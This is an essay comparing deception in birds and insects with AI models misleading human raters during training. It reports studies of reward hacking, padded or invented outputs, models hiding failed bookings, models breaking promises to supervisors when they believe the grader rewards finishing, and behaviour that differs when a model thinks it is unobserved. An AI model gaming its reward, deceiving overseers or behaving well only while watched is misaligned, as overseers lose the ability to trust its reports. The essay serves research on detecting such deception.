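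Prinias do seem to become stricter when they have reason to expect a foreign egg. Female cuckoo finches look like female bishops, which are harmless weaver birds. Feeney, Troscianko and colleagues (2015), in *Evidence for aggressive mimicry in an adult brood parasitic bird*, placed preserved birds near prinia nests. Prinias were equally aggressive toward the two kinds of female, and were more likely to reject an experimental egg after seeing either one than after seeing a male bishop, which looks different.

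A drawback of this defense is that many of the females prinias attack must be harmless weavers. Birdwatchers in southern Africa report weavers of this group at least ten times as often as cuckoo finches.

### Why some hosts tolerate parasites

Hosts that reject eggs sometimes reject the wrong one. In six of the 114 drongo experiments, the owner threw out an egg of its own, and in four of those it kept the foreign egg. Whether a defense is worthwhile therefore depends on how often parasites lay in the host's nests. Suppose a host that inspects its eggs saves a brood of three in 90% of parasitized nests but loses one egg by mistake in 5% of the others. Inspection then saves more eggs than it loses if parasites target more than about 2% of nests. If the host instead loses an egg in 30% of unparasitized nests, the threshold rises to 10%. Caves and colleagues recorded parasitism rates between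 about 2% and 43% among the host species in their region, so some hosts could do better by tolerating foreign eggs, especially those whose own eggs vary a lot within a clutch.

Other hosts may not have had time to evolve a defense. Hosts of the common cuckoo, a close relative of the African cuckoo, often reject foreign eggs weakly or not at all, and their eggs vary less between females. Lund and colleagues suggest that the arms race between the common cuckoo and its hosts may be younger, because Africa escaped the widespread glaciations that disrupted habitats elsewhere. Defenses can also outlast the threat. The rattling cisticola still rejects foreign eggs, although Spottiswoode and Stevens found no parasitism in 211 breeding records at their site. They have evidence that it was once a host there. Without parasites, however, defenses can eventually weaken. Caves and colleagues cite two studies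 of birds that people had introduced to places without their parasites. Within 100 to 200 years, the birds' eggs differed less between females and varied more within each clutch.

The two sides may also have unequal stakes. In 1979 Dawkins and Krebs called this the life-dinner principle, because a rabbit runs for its life while the fox chasing it runs only for its dinner, so selection for speed should be stronger on rabbits. Every cuckoo descends from cuckoos whose eggs fooled a host, but many of a host's ancestors never met a cuckoo, and those that did could often breed again. This gives cuckoos an advantage in the arms race but does not guarantee that they win. Assuming 20 eggs a year, Lund and colleagues estimate that a female African cuckoo at their site produces one fledgling about every four years, compared with more than five a year for a common cuckoo.

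Training on ratings makes the stakes even less equal, because every rated output can change the policy, while a rater who approves a bad output usually loses nothing.

### What adaptation requires

Receivers that adapt by learning need three things:

- Something must reveal the mistake.
- The cost of the mistake must reach the receiver.
- A difference that the receiver can use must remain between deceptive and honest items.

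A bird that attacks a wasp is hurt at once and can avoid similar insects afterward. The great tits that opened dishes in search of mealworms got equally clear feedback.

Evolution does not require the first condition. A host that raises a cuckoo chick may never find out, but it leaves fewer offspring, so the habit of accepting cuckoo eggs becomes rarer. Raters' habits do not spread or disappear in this way unless an employer dismisses the less accurate raters, which requires knowing the right answers. Most improvement in raters must therefore come from learning.

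A rater who approves a wrong answer usually never hears about the mistake. If a rater approves 20 misleading outputs a day and an auditor rechecks 2% of them, the rater learns of about two mistakes in a working week, and those two may have little in common. If the three conditions are right, raters without outcome feedback should not improve with practice, and they may become confident in cues that do not work. Raters with feedback should improve until they cannot tell the remaining deceptions from honest work.

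Rating instructions can change in response to errors that no rater noticed. If a user complains about an invented quotation, for example, a developer that wants to keep selling its product can tell every rater to check quotations. The prediction is that new instructions will reduce the faults they name, but training will continue to favor the faults they leave out, even if raters follow the instructions carefully.

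Being misled does not harm a reward model, but retraining penalizes its scores wherever they conflict with new labels, and so changes them. Retraining should therefore correct the errors that the new labels reveal, though further training is then likely to lead the policy to exploit others. Retraining cannot correct an error that all the raters share, such as approving the robot's false grasps.

### People with and without outcome feedback

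Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, tested whether people had become suspicious of messages now that AI can write them. They asked 647 people in the United States to read an email, such as a thank-you note from a friend or a job applicant's cover letter, and judge its sender. ChatGPT had written all the emails. The researchers told some readers that the sender had used AI, some that the sender had written every word, some that either was possible, and the rest nothing.

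Readers who knew the sender had used AI rated the sender −0.94 on a scale where zero is the average. Readers who believed the sender had written the email gave a rating of 0.39, and those who were told nothing gave 0.43, so the readers who were told nothing showed no sign of suspicion. Yet 45.7% of all participants had used AI to write or edit a message in the previous two weeks. People who knew more about AI tools did not judge the sender differently.

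Readers who heard that the email could have been written by a person or by AI gave an average of 0.13. If they were averaging the two possibilities, they put the chance of AI authorship at about 19%. That estimate may be reasonable, though Zhu and Molnar consider it too trusting. Participants had used AI for messages on an average of 2.25 days out of 14, or 16% of days, and many had probably used it only to edit their own text. The stronger finding is that people did not consider AI at all until someone mentioned it.

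Zhu and Molnar suggest that few people have discovered that an authentic-looking message was AI-generated, which would mean the first condition is not met. They also suggest that wrongly accusing a friend may seem worse than being fooled, which under the acceptance rule would be a good reason to give senders the benefit of the doubt. The experiment tested neither explanation. Also, using AI to write a sincere thank-you note need not mislead anyone about anything important.

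An experiment on outcome feedback gives more direct evidence. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of short passages, one by a person and one by GPT-4o, and asked which was human. Half the participants, chosen at random, learned after every pair whether they were right. They chose correctly 65.1% of the time and improved as they went, while the others chose correctly 55.4% of the time and did not improve.

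People without feedback also misjudged their own ability. When they were most confident, they were right less than half the time. They tended to assume that the passage they found easier to read was the human one, so they did far better when this was true. People with feedback relied on this assumption less. The results support the prediction for raters, but the feedback was unusually good because it was immediate and covered every choice. It also concerned who wrote a text, not whether the text was true.

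Practice may help receivers recognize AI text when it includes feedback. According to *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), only one participant in a pilot study detected AI text accurately, and that person edited such text every day. The researchers then looked for others with similar experience and assembled a group of five accurate detectors. People who edit AI text know its source, which gives them feedback that someone reading an email usually lacks. However, the researchers chose these five people for their accuracy, so the study does not establish that experience made them accurate.

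In the simulated shop built by Liang and colleagues, customers' first ratings of the chatbot trained on immediate judgments had no significant correlation with how well their purchases served them. Ratings fell once customers learned the outcome, but this does not show that they became harder to mislead. To test that, the researchers would have had to send the same customers back to the shop and expose them to new false claims.

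Liang and colleagues also propose using an AI model to simulate outcomes for feedback when real outcomes are slow or dangerous. The simulation can contain errors and still be useful, because it does not depend on the chatbot's claims. For example, if a chatbot falsely promises that a television has 8K resolution, the promise does not change the resolution of the simulated television.

Ratings from real users offer a weaker test. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down, looking for signs that the AI had distorted the user's beliefs, values or actions. Users approved of conversations with the potential for such harm more often than average. Approval was well below average when there were signs that the AI had actually distorted a user's values or actions, but still above average when there were signs that it had distorted the user's beliefs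 about reality.

We would expect this pattern if people withdraw approval only when they discover the harm, since someone who still holds a false belief has not discovered it. But part of the pattern comes from the method, because the signs of distorted values and actions often included expressions of regret, and people who express regret are less likely to give a thumbs-up.

### What rating instructions leave out

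*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) is a good test of the prediction about instructions, although it used AI judges instead of human raters. Each medical or scientific question came with a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer should meet. An AI judge decided which criteria an answer met, and the answer's reward was the weighted share of criteria it met. The researchers trained some models with a weak judge and others with a strong one, then had three more capable AI models check the judges' decisions.

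All three checkers rejected many of the criteria that the weak judge newly approved. For medical questions, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%, so the strong judge was much harder to exploit, though not immune.

Even a judge that followed the rubrics more faithfully could not correct for faults they did not mention. Capable AI models that used the rubric preferred the answers of the model trained with the strong judge, while those that judged overall quality without the rubric preferred the original model's. Training had made answers more complete, which the rubrics mostly rewarded, but less accurate, relevant and concise.

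Developers can revise the instructions. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says rubrics that change during training and rules against particular behaviors can help, but do not in themselves detect the exploitation. Someone therefore still has to notice a fault before developers can write a rule against it.

### Penalties that change during training

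Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, gave this job to an AI model. They trained one language model to reply to patients as a counselor and another to write stories. A reward model based on human preferences scored both models' outputs. Every five training steps, a separate AI model read 32 outputs and looked for undesirable habits that the reward model seemed to score highly. It could add one penalty at a time to a list, and a smaller model checked every new output against the whole list. A penalty stayed on the list until no output in the sample triggered it.

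Without penalties, both models drifted into odd habits. About 60% of the counselor's replies came to begin with "Okay", and almost all the stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The reward model's scores kept rising while scores on outside tests of quality rose and then fell:

| Average score on an outside test | Best during training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Counseling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 |
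| Counseling, with changing penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 |
| Stories, reward model only | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| Stories, with changing penalties | 62.1 | 60.8 |

The penalties make common faults less rewarding, much as predators' experience limits the success of common mimics. A single reply that begins with "Okay" is harmless, so a rater who sees one reply at a time has no reason to object. The fault is visible only to someone who compares many replies. Dropping unused penalties is risky because a habit could return once nothing discourages it. Introduced birds lost a similar defense, their egg signatures, in places without parasites.

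Baldo and colleagues also tried correcting the reward model. They took replies that showed the habits they had found, paired each with a better reply to the same patient, and added about 15,000 such pairs to the original 30,000 or so. Then they restarted training with the new reward model. Quality again rose and then fell, while the new reward model's scores kept rising. Most of the habits the AI model identified this time were different.

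This matches the prediction for retrained reward models, but the test was not very strong. The better reply in each pair had to score in the top quarter under the old reward model, so the new data may have preserved that model's other biases. An AI model also chose the faults, and no person rated the new pairs. Fresh human ratings might have worked better. Evidence on repeated retraining is still limited, and *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found no earlier systematic study of how far such retraining prevents a policy from exploiting its reward model.

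Most of these habits, such as starting a reply with "Okay", do not mislead anyone. An AI model that checks outputs for suspicious patterns may also miss a well-made falsehood, so the experiment provides more evidence about repetitive faults than about convincing lies.

### Honesty or better mimicry

When receivers get better at detecting deception, senders sometimes become more convincing rather than more honest. Spottiswoode and Stevens note that common cuckoos have separate races for different hosts, and that races whose hosts reject foreign eggs more readily lay more convincing eggs. A cuckoo has no honest alternative, since it cannot lay a real host egg. An AI model can often give a correct answer or admit failure, so a stricter rater could push it toward either honesty or more convincing deception.

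Which way it goes can depend on how much stricter the rater becomes. Suppose a model faces a problem it cannot solve. Before training, it admits this 89% of the time, gives a crude wrong answer 10% of the time and gives a polished wrong answer 1% of the time. An approved answer earns 1, and an admission always earns 0.3. With β at 0.1, the formula for training under a KL penalty gives these results:

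| Rater | Crude answers approved | Polished answers approved | Final share: crude | Final share: polished | Final share: admission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 90% | 95% | 84% | 14% | 2% |
| Careful | 20% | 80% | 2% | 62% | 37% |
| Expert | 5% | 25% | 1% | 1% | 98% |

Replacing the careless rater with the careful one reduces the total share of wrong answers from 98% to 63%, but polished wrong answers become more than four times as common. The expert catches enough of both obvious and polished errors to make admission the best choice. A developer who improves the raters only partway and then counts only obvious errors would think the problem nearly solved.

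Experimental results are mixed on whether better checking pushes models toward subtler deception. In the study by Williams and colleagues, filtering out false booking confirmations led the model to talk users out of booking, a subtler way to hide the failure. Mahmoud and colleagues saw less sign of such a shift. Their strong judge wrongly approved about a seventh as many criteria as the weak one, but the kinds of mistakes were nearly the same. The most common was approving an answer that met only one part of a two-part criterion. On a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the strong judge kept improving, while the one trained with the weak judge eventually got worse. However, the counts of wrong approvals include only those that all three checkers caught, so they leave out any answer that fooled even one checker.

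*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) avoided this difficulty by using a task where a program can calculate the exact truth. A small language model had to explain why a set of security rules allowed or blocked a request, and the program worked out which facts had decided the outcome. One flawed reward checked only whether the cited facts were enough to justify the decision. Adding irrelevant facts never lowered this reward, so the model learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight facts when only three mattered. Its reward reached 0.94 out of 1, while the true quality of its explanations fell from 0.73 to 0.67.

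When Arunkumar and colleagues rewarded true quality instead, true quality rose to 0.87, even on security rules that the model had not seen in training. The flawed reward did harm in all ten repetitions, though the amount varied widely. Some less accurate rewards did no harm, because they still ranked better explanations above worse ones.

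## Telling selected deception from planned deception

The model that padded its explanations with irrelevant facts may have had no representation of the program that scored them. Padding became common because training rewarded it. Another model could write the same text because it had worked out what the program overlooks. A rater could not tell the two models apart until something changed, such as the rater or the checks. The difference matters because developers can often measure a reinforced habit and train it away, but a model that plans may adjust to the measurement.

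### Mitchell's four levels

In 1986 the psychologist Robert Mitchell sorted animal deception into four levels. At the first, an animal deceives by its appearance and cannot stop, like a butterfly with eyespots. At the second, it performs an inborn act when it notices another animal, like an opossum playing dead. At the third, it has learned the act by trial and error. At the fourth, it acts because of what the other animal believes or will believe.

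Planned deception is Mitchell's fourth level, and selected deception covers the levels below it. A hoverfly's bands are at the lowest level, and the flashes of a hunting *Photuris* firefly are at the second.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, reduce the four levels to three, which they call passive, conditioned and complex. They merge inborn and learned acts because that distinction has no obvious counterpart in a language model. One of their passive examples is an image generator that trains against a second network until that network cannot distinguish the generated images from real ones. The generator does not decide to fool anything, and it cannot do otherwise.

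Smith and colleagues illustrate conditioned deception with a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may want its owner to believe something false, or it may simply have learned that whining opens the door. They suggest watching what the dog does when the owner is clearly skeptical. If it keeps whining, it is probably following a habit. If it stops, the result is harder to interpret, because the dog may have learned that a certain look on the owner's face means the door will stay shut. The test therefore works best when the owner shows skepticism in a way the dog has never seen.

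### Drongos that change their calls

The fork-tailed drongo, which steals food by giving false alarms, comes closer to planning than most deceptive animals. *Deception by Flexible Alarm Mimicry in an African Bird* (Flower, Gribble and Ridley, 2014) reports on 64 wild drongos in the Kalahari Desert. Each drongo had between 9 and 32 types of alarm call, averaging 17. Of the 51 types recorded in false alarms, 45 imitated other species.

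Varying the alarm calls keeps victims responding. Researchers gave pied babblers food and played them three alarm calls, 20 minutes apart. When all three calls were the same, the babblers returned to their food sooner each time. When the third call was different, they stayed away about as long as before.

Drongos take advantage of this. In 151 cases where a drongo tried to rob the same target again, it changed its call 74% of the time. It was more likely to change its call after a failed attempt, and more likely to get the food when it did.

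A simple rule would produce this pattern: after a success, often repeat the call, and after a failure, usually switch. A drongo following this rule has to remember its last call and whether it got food, but it doesn't need to understand why the call failed. Some researchers instead treat such flexibility as evidence of a theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and other mental states to others, because the bird seems to know that its victim has stopped believing it.

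A bird that chose at random among 17 equally common calls would change calls 94% of the time, so the high rate of change is not impressive in itself. The link between failure and change does need explaining, and trial-and-error learning can explain it. Flower and colleagues caution that different species may produce similar behavior by different mechanisms.

A more telling experiment would let a drongo watch a babbler get used to false starling alarms from a loudspeaker. A drongo that understood what the babbler had learned might avoid starling alarms the first time it tried to rob that babbler, while one that switched alarms only after its own failures would not.

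The same caution applies to a chatbot that offers a new excuse when a user rejects the old one. If training included many conversations in which a second excuse won approval, the chatbot may have learned to switch excuses much as a drongo could learn to switch alarm calls.

### Tests for planning

Suppose raters checked dates during training but never checked quotations, and the resulting model gets dates right but invents quotations. The two explanations then make different predictions:

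| Change | If the deception is selected | If the deception is planned |
|---|---|---|
| Raters stop approving invented quotations, and training continues | Invented quotations become rarer gradually | They stop once the model has evidence of the change |
| Raters stop approving them, but training has ended | They continue | They stop once the model has evidence of the change |
| The model reads that a new rater checks quotations | They continue | They stop at once |
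| The model reads that a new rater never checks dates | Dates stay accurate | False dates may appear where they would win approval |

The last row is the most informative. Training never rewarded false dates, so a model relying on reinforced habit could not exploit this rater's weakness, while a planner could do so the first time it read about the weakness.

A sudden change in behavior can still have a simpler explanation than planning, since training may have taught the model to be careful whenever a prompt mentions checking. An experimenter can test for this by telling some copies of the model that the rater checks quotations and others that the rater checks dates. If invented quotations fall from 30% to 5% in both groups, the mention of a check is probably responsible. If they fall only in the group told about quotations, the model has used the content of the message. A third group should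 be told only that accuracy is important, because an honest but careless model might also improve when someone draws its attention to quotations.

Failure to change does not prove a habit either, because the model might disbelieve the message, or treat it as a test and do what it thinks the experimenter wants. Smith and colleagues add that language models are harder to interpret than animals. If we know what an animal wants, we can often infer what it believes from what it does, and we can usually assume motives such as hunger and fear. With a language model, we are often unsure of both its goals and its beliefs. Its apparent beliefs also shift with the prompt, and it readily takes on whatever role the prompt seems to call for.

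Smith and colleagues hold that a system has a belief to the extent that treating it as having that belief predicts what it does. By that standard, a model that responded correctly to every unfamiliar rater described to it would have beliefs about raters, whatever mechanism produced them, even a very general habit.

### How selection can produce a planner

Selection and planning are compatible, because training can reinforce planning itself. Evolution produced the human ability to plan, and people still plan their lies.

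Whether training favors planning depends partly on how much raters differ. Suppose a model trains on 100 equally common kinds of task, and the rater for each overlooks something different. A habit that exploits one rater and adds 0.5 to the reward on that rater's tasks raises the average reward by only 0.005. A general tendency to work out what the current rater overlooks might succeed on 60 kinds of task and add 0.3 on each. That would raise the average by 0.18, which is 36 times as much as the single habit does.

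If all raters share one weakness, such as trusting a confident tone, a habit that exploits it works nearly as well as planning and is simpler to learn. Raters saw the robot that only appeared to grasp objects from a single camera angle, so modeling the raters would not have improved its ratings.

Training can reinforce a tendency only if the model sometimes shows it already. Language models first learn from human writing, which is full of people working out what a teacher, a customer or a judge wants to hear, so they probably start with some tendency to do the same.

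In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) hypothesize that exploiting flawed rewards can teach a model to treat its evaluator as something separate from the task, and that the model could then apply this lesson to new evaluators and tasks. If so, both explanations would be true of the same output. Selection would explain why the model considers its evaluator at all, and planning why it chose one false statement over another.

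### Lies that can still affect the listener

In *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, Taylor and Bergen (2025) tested whether models misrepresent their choices more often when doing so could help them. They had 18 language models play games for points without telling them to deceive. In the main game, matching pennies, one player gains when the two choices match and the other gains when they differ. The model chose A or B and sent a message to the other player, who then chose. In another version, the other player chose before receiving the message, so a lie could achieve nothing.

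Eleven of the 18 models misrepresented their choice significantly more often when the message could still make a difference. Eleven models also did so more often in matching pennies than in a game where every outcome was worth zero points, but this payoff effect remained significant in only four models after correction for multiple comparisons.

This is evidence against a fixed habit of making false statements, because the models' behavior depended on whether a lie could help. It is weaker evidence of planning. Books and websites describe bluffing in competitive games, so a model could imitate a bluffing player without working out what its partner will believe. Taylor and Bergen accept this possibility, although they consider their version of the game too unusual for the models to have simply memorized it.

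Wording can also strongly affect the models' behavior. When the prompt added "Remember that lying is morally wrong", eight models misrepresented their choices less often. The reminder changed neither the payoffs nor what the partner knew, so it should not have affected a model that was only maximizing points.

Taylor and Bergen came closest to testing for a theory of mind in a follow-up with one model, Llama 3 70B. When they stated more explicitly what the other player knew, the model misrepresented its choices less often. It may have taken account of the other player's beliefs or simply reacted to the extra detail in the prompt. They do not claim that any of the models had intentions, and they use Mitchell's definition of deception, which does not require intent. The study used models that are now old, such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, so its results may not apply to current ones.

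### Beliefs about the grader

A stronger test changes what a model believes about its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) applied this test to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that aimed to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training.

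The researchers trained copies of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, because a capable model might recognize the test if the prompt simply stated the grader's preferences. One copy was trained on documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and another on documents in which the reverse is true. The documents described what each party wanted but not how AI models behave, so the copies had no example to imitate.

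Each copy then faced a programming task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, although it needed the tool to finish. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Version of the model | Believed the grader rewards finishing | Believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Neither copy had received any reward for its new behavior. If the behavior had been a habit unrelated to the grader, both sets of documents should have affected it about equally, yet the late version's behavior depended heavily on which set it had read. The difference in behavior under the two beliefs also grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training, as we would expect if training had reinforced attention to the grader. A second task, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar result.

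Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless choices of programming style. As training went on, the model sided with the grader against users or OpenAI's leadership more often, while its choices in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on some programming tasks and uncertain on others.

Training models to cheat on tests also increased their shift toward the grader's preferred style, although the style had nothing to do with cheating. This fits the hypothesis of Wang and colleagues. The average shift rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, but only from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5.

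These results are good evidence that some models act on beliefs about what earns reward. They do not quite establish planned deception, which requires the model to represent what the deceived party will believe. In the promise task, the grader rewards finishing, but the model misleads the supervisor. A model could break its promise because it wants the reward, without considering what the supervisor will think. In one transcript, chosen as an illustration, the model did call its plan "explicit deception". Such transcripts suggest planning in individual cases, but one chosen example cannot show how common it is.

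Other researchers have looked for representations of evaluators inside models. A paper in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model apparently believed that someone was evaluating it but did not say so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that, on prompts from an honesty test, at least 93.9% of the outputs of each of six models did not state any awareness of an evaluation. But a model can represent something without mentioning it, so looking for such evidence in its words may not be enough.

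A model can know that it is being evaluated without knowing what the evaluator overlooks. Even that limited knowledge can affect its behavior. *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* reports broad changes in a model's personality when researchers pushed its internal activity toward a representation of an automated grader.

Højmark and colleagues also review an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers suppressed a representation of the grader inside Claude Fable 5. The model's behavior changed, and it earned less reward in training. If the representation increases reward, selection during training would tend to preserve and strengthen it.

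### How much evidence a claim about intent needs

In *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) distinguish behavioral evidence of what a model does, functional evidence of what its behavior causes, and causal-mechanistic evidence of why the behavior happens. They argue that a claim about intent needs causal-mechanistic evidence, which requires changing a suspected cause and ruling out other explanations.

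"Functional" here refers to a behavior's consequences, not to its having the function of misleading in the sense biologists and philosophers use. Wen and colleagues provided functional evidence when they found that trained outputs misled real readers, but this does not show whether the model planned to mislead them. Taylor and Bergen's games provide mainly behavioral evidence. Højmark and colleagues changed the models' beliefs directly, so their evidence is causal, though for the narrower claim that beliefs about the grader affect behavior.

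The standard also applies to selected deception, since saying that an output exists because it misled raters in the past is also a claim about its cause. Researchers who find no evidence of planning cannot assume that reinforcement produced the output, because it may be an error or an imitation of human text.

Gupta and colleagues tested two probes, simple classifiers trained to detect deception from a model's internal activity. The probes often raised false alarms when the model was openly sarcastic or recited a deceptive line at the user's request. A positive result may therefore reflect only deceptive-sounding text, rather than intent to deceive. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares studies of AI scheming with attempts to teach apes language. In Gupta and colleagues' summary of its argument, the ape researchers relied on anecdotes and attributed too many human traits to their subjects.

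There is a reasonable case for acting on weaker evidence. Planned deception could do serious harm before anyone proved it was planned, and demands for more proof have delayed regulation of dangers such as tobacco. Gupta and colleagues agree that behavioral evidence can justify monitoring and further investigation, and object only to describing uncertain evidence as settled.

Smith and colleagues thought that when training leads a model to seem convincing to an automated rater, the behavior is probably best explained as a reflex. That remains the better starting assumption for a narrow task with one unchanging rater. The results from o3 make it a much less reliable assumption for late versions of models trained on many tasks with different graders. However, the study tested only programming and related tasks, and its models had no safety training.

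### Biological predictions when models plan

The limit given earlier still applies to planned deception, because the share of misleading outputs a rater should tolerate depends on the rater's gains and losses, not on how the model produces the outputs. Raters still need outcome feedback to learn from their mistakes, because a planned falsehood is no easier to notice than a reinforced one.

Negative frequency dependence still applies, but more weakly, when a deceiver can switch signals. Suppose a babbler ignores a call after two false alarms but forgets overnight. A drongo with one call could fool it twice a day, and a drongo with 17 calls could fool it 34 times. A model that plans could likewise switch to another kind of misleading output once raters learned to recognize the first.

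Varying its signals does not help a sender when receivers judge it by how often it has deceived them before. Flower and colleagues suggest that animals able to recognize individual drongos could resist them this way. Receivers can also consider the situation in which a signal is given. Tufted capuchin monkeys give false alarms to draw rivals away from food, but *Proximate Factors Underpinning Receiver Responses to Deceptive False Alarm Calls* (Wheeler and Hammerschmidt, 2012) notes that listeners often ignore alarms in such situations. Raters facing a model that plans would do better to track how often it misleads them on each kind of task than to memorize the signs of its last deception.

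The condition for deterrence also holds for planned deception, and announcing a penalty becomes more useful. Rare checks with large penalties work badly against a reinforced habit, but a planner that believed the announcement and wanted reward would stop deceiving at once. Its honesty might last only as long as it expected the checks. The late version of o3 broke its promise in only 9% of cases when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. Højmark and colleagues warn that this good behavior may disappear when a model thinks nobody is grading it.

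Predictions about the speed and path of selection are less likely to hold when the model plans. Selection alone spreads rare outputs slowly and is unlikely to assemble a deception whose parts each lower ratings on their own. A model that plans could combine those parts in one attempt, and if raters approved of the result, training would reinforce the planning that produced it.
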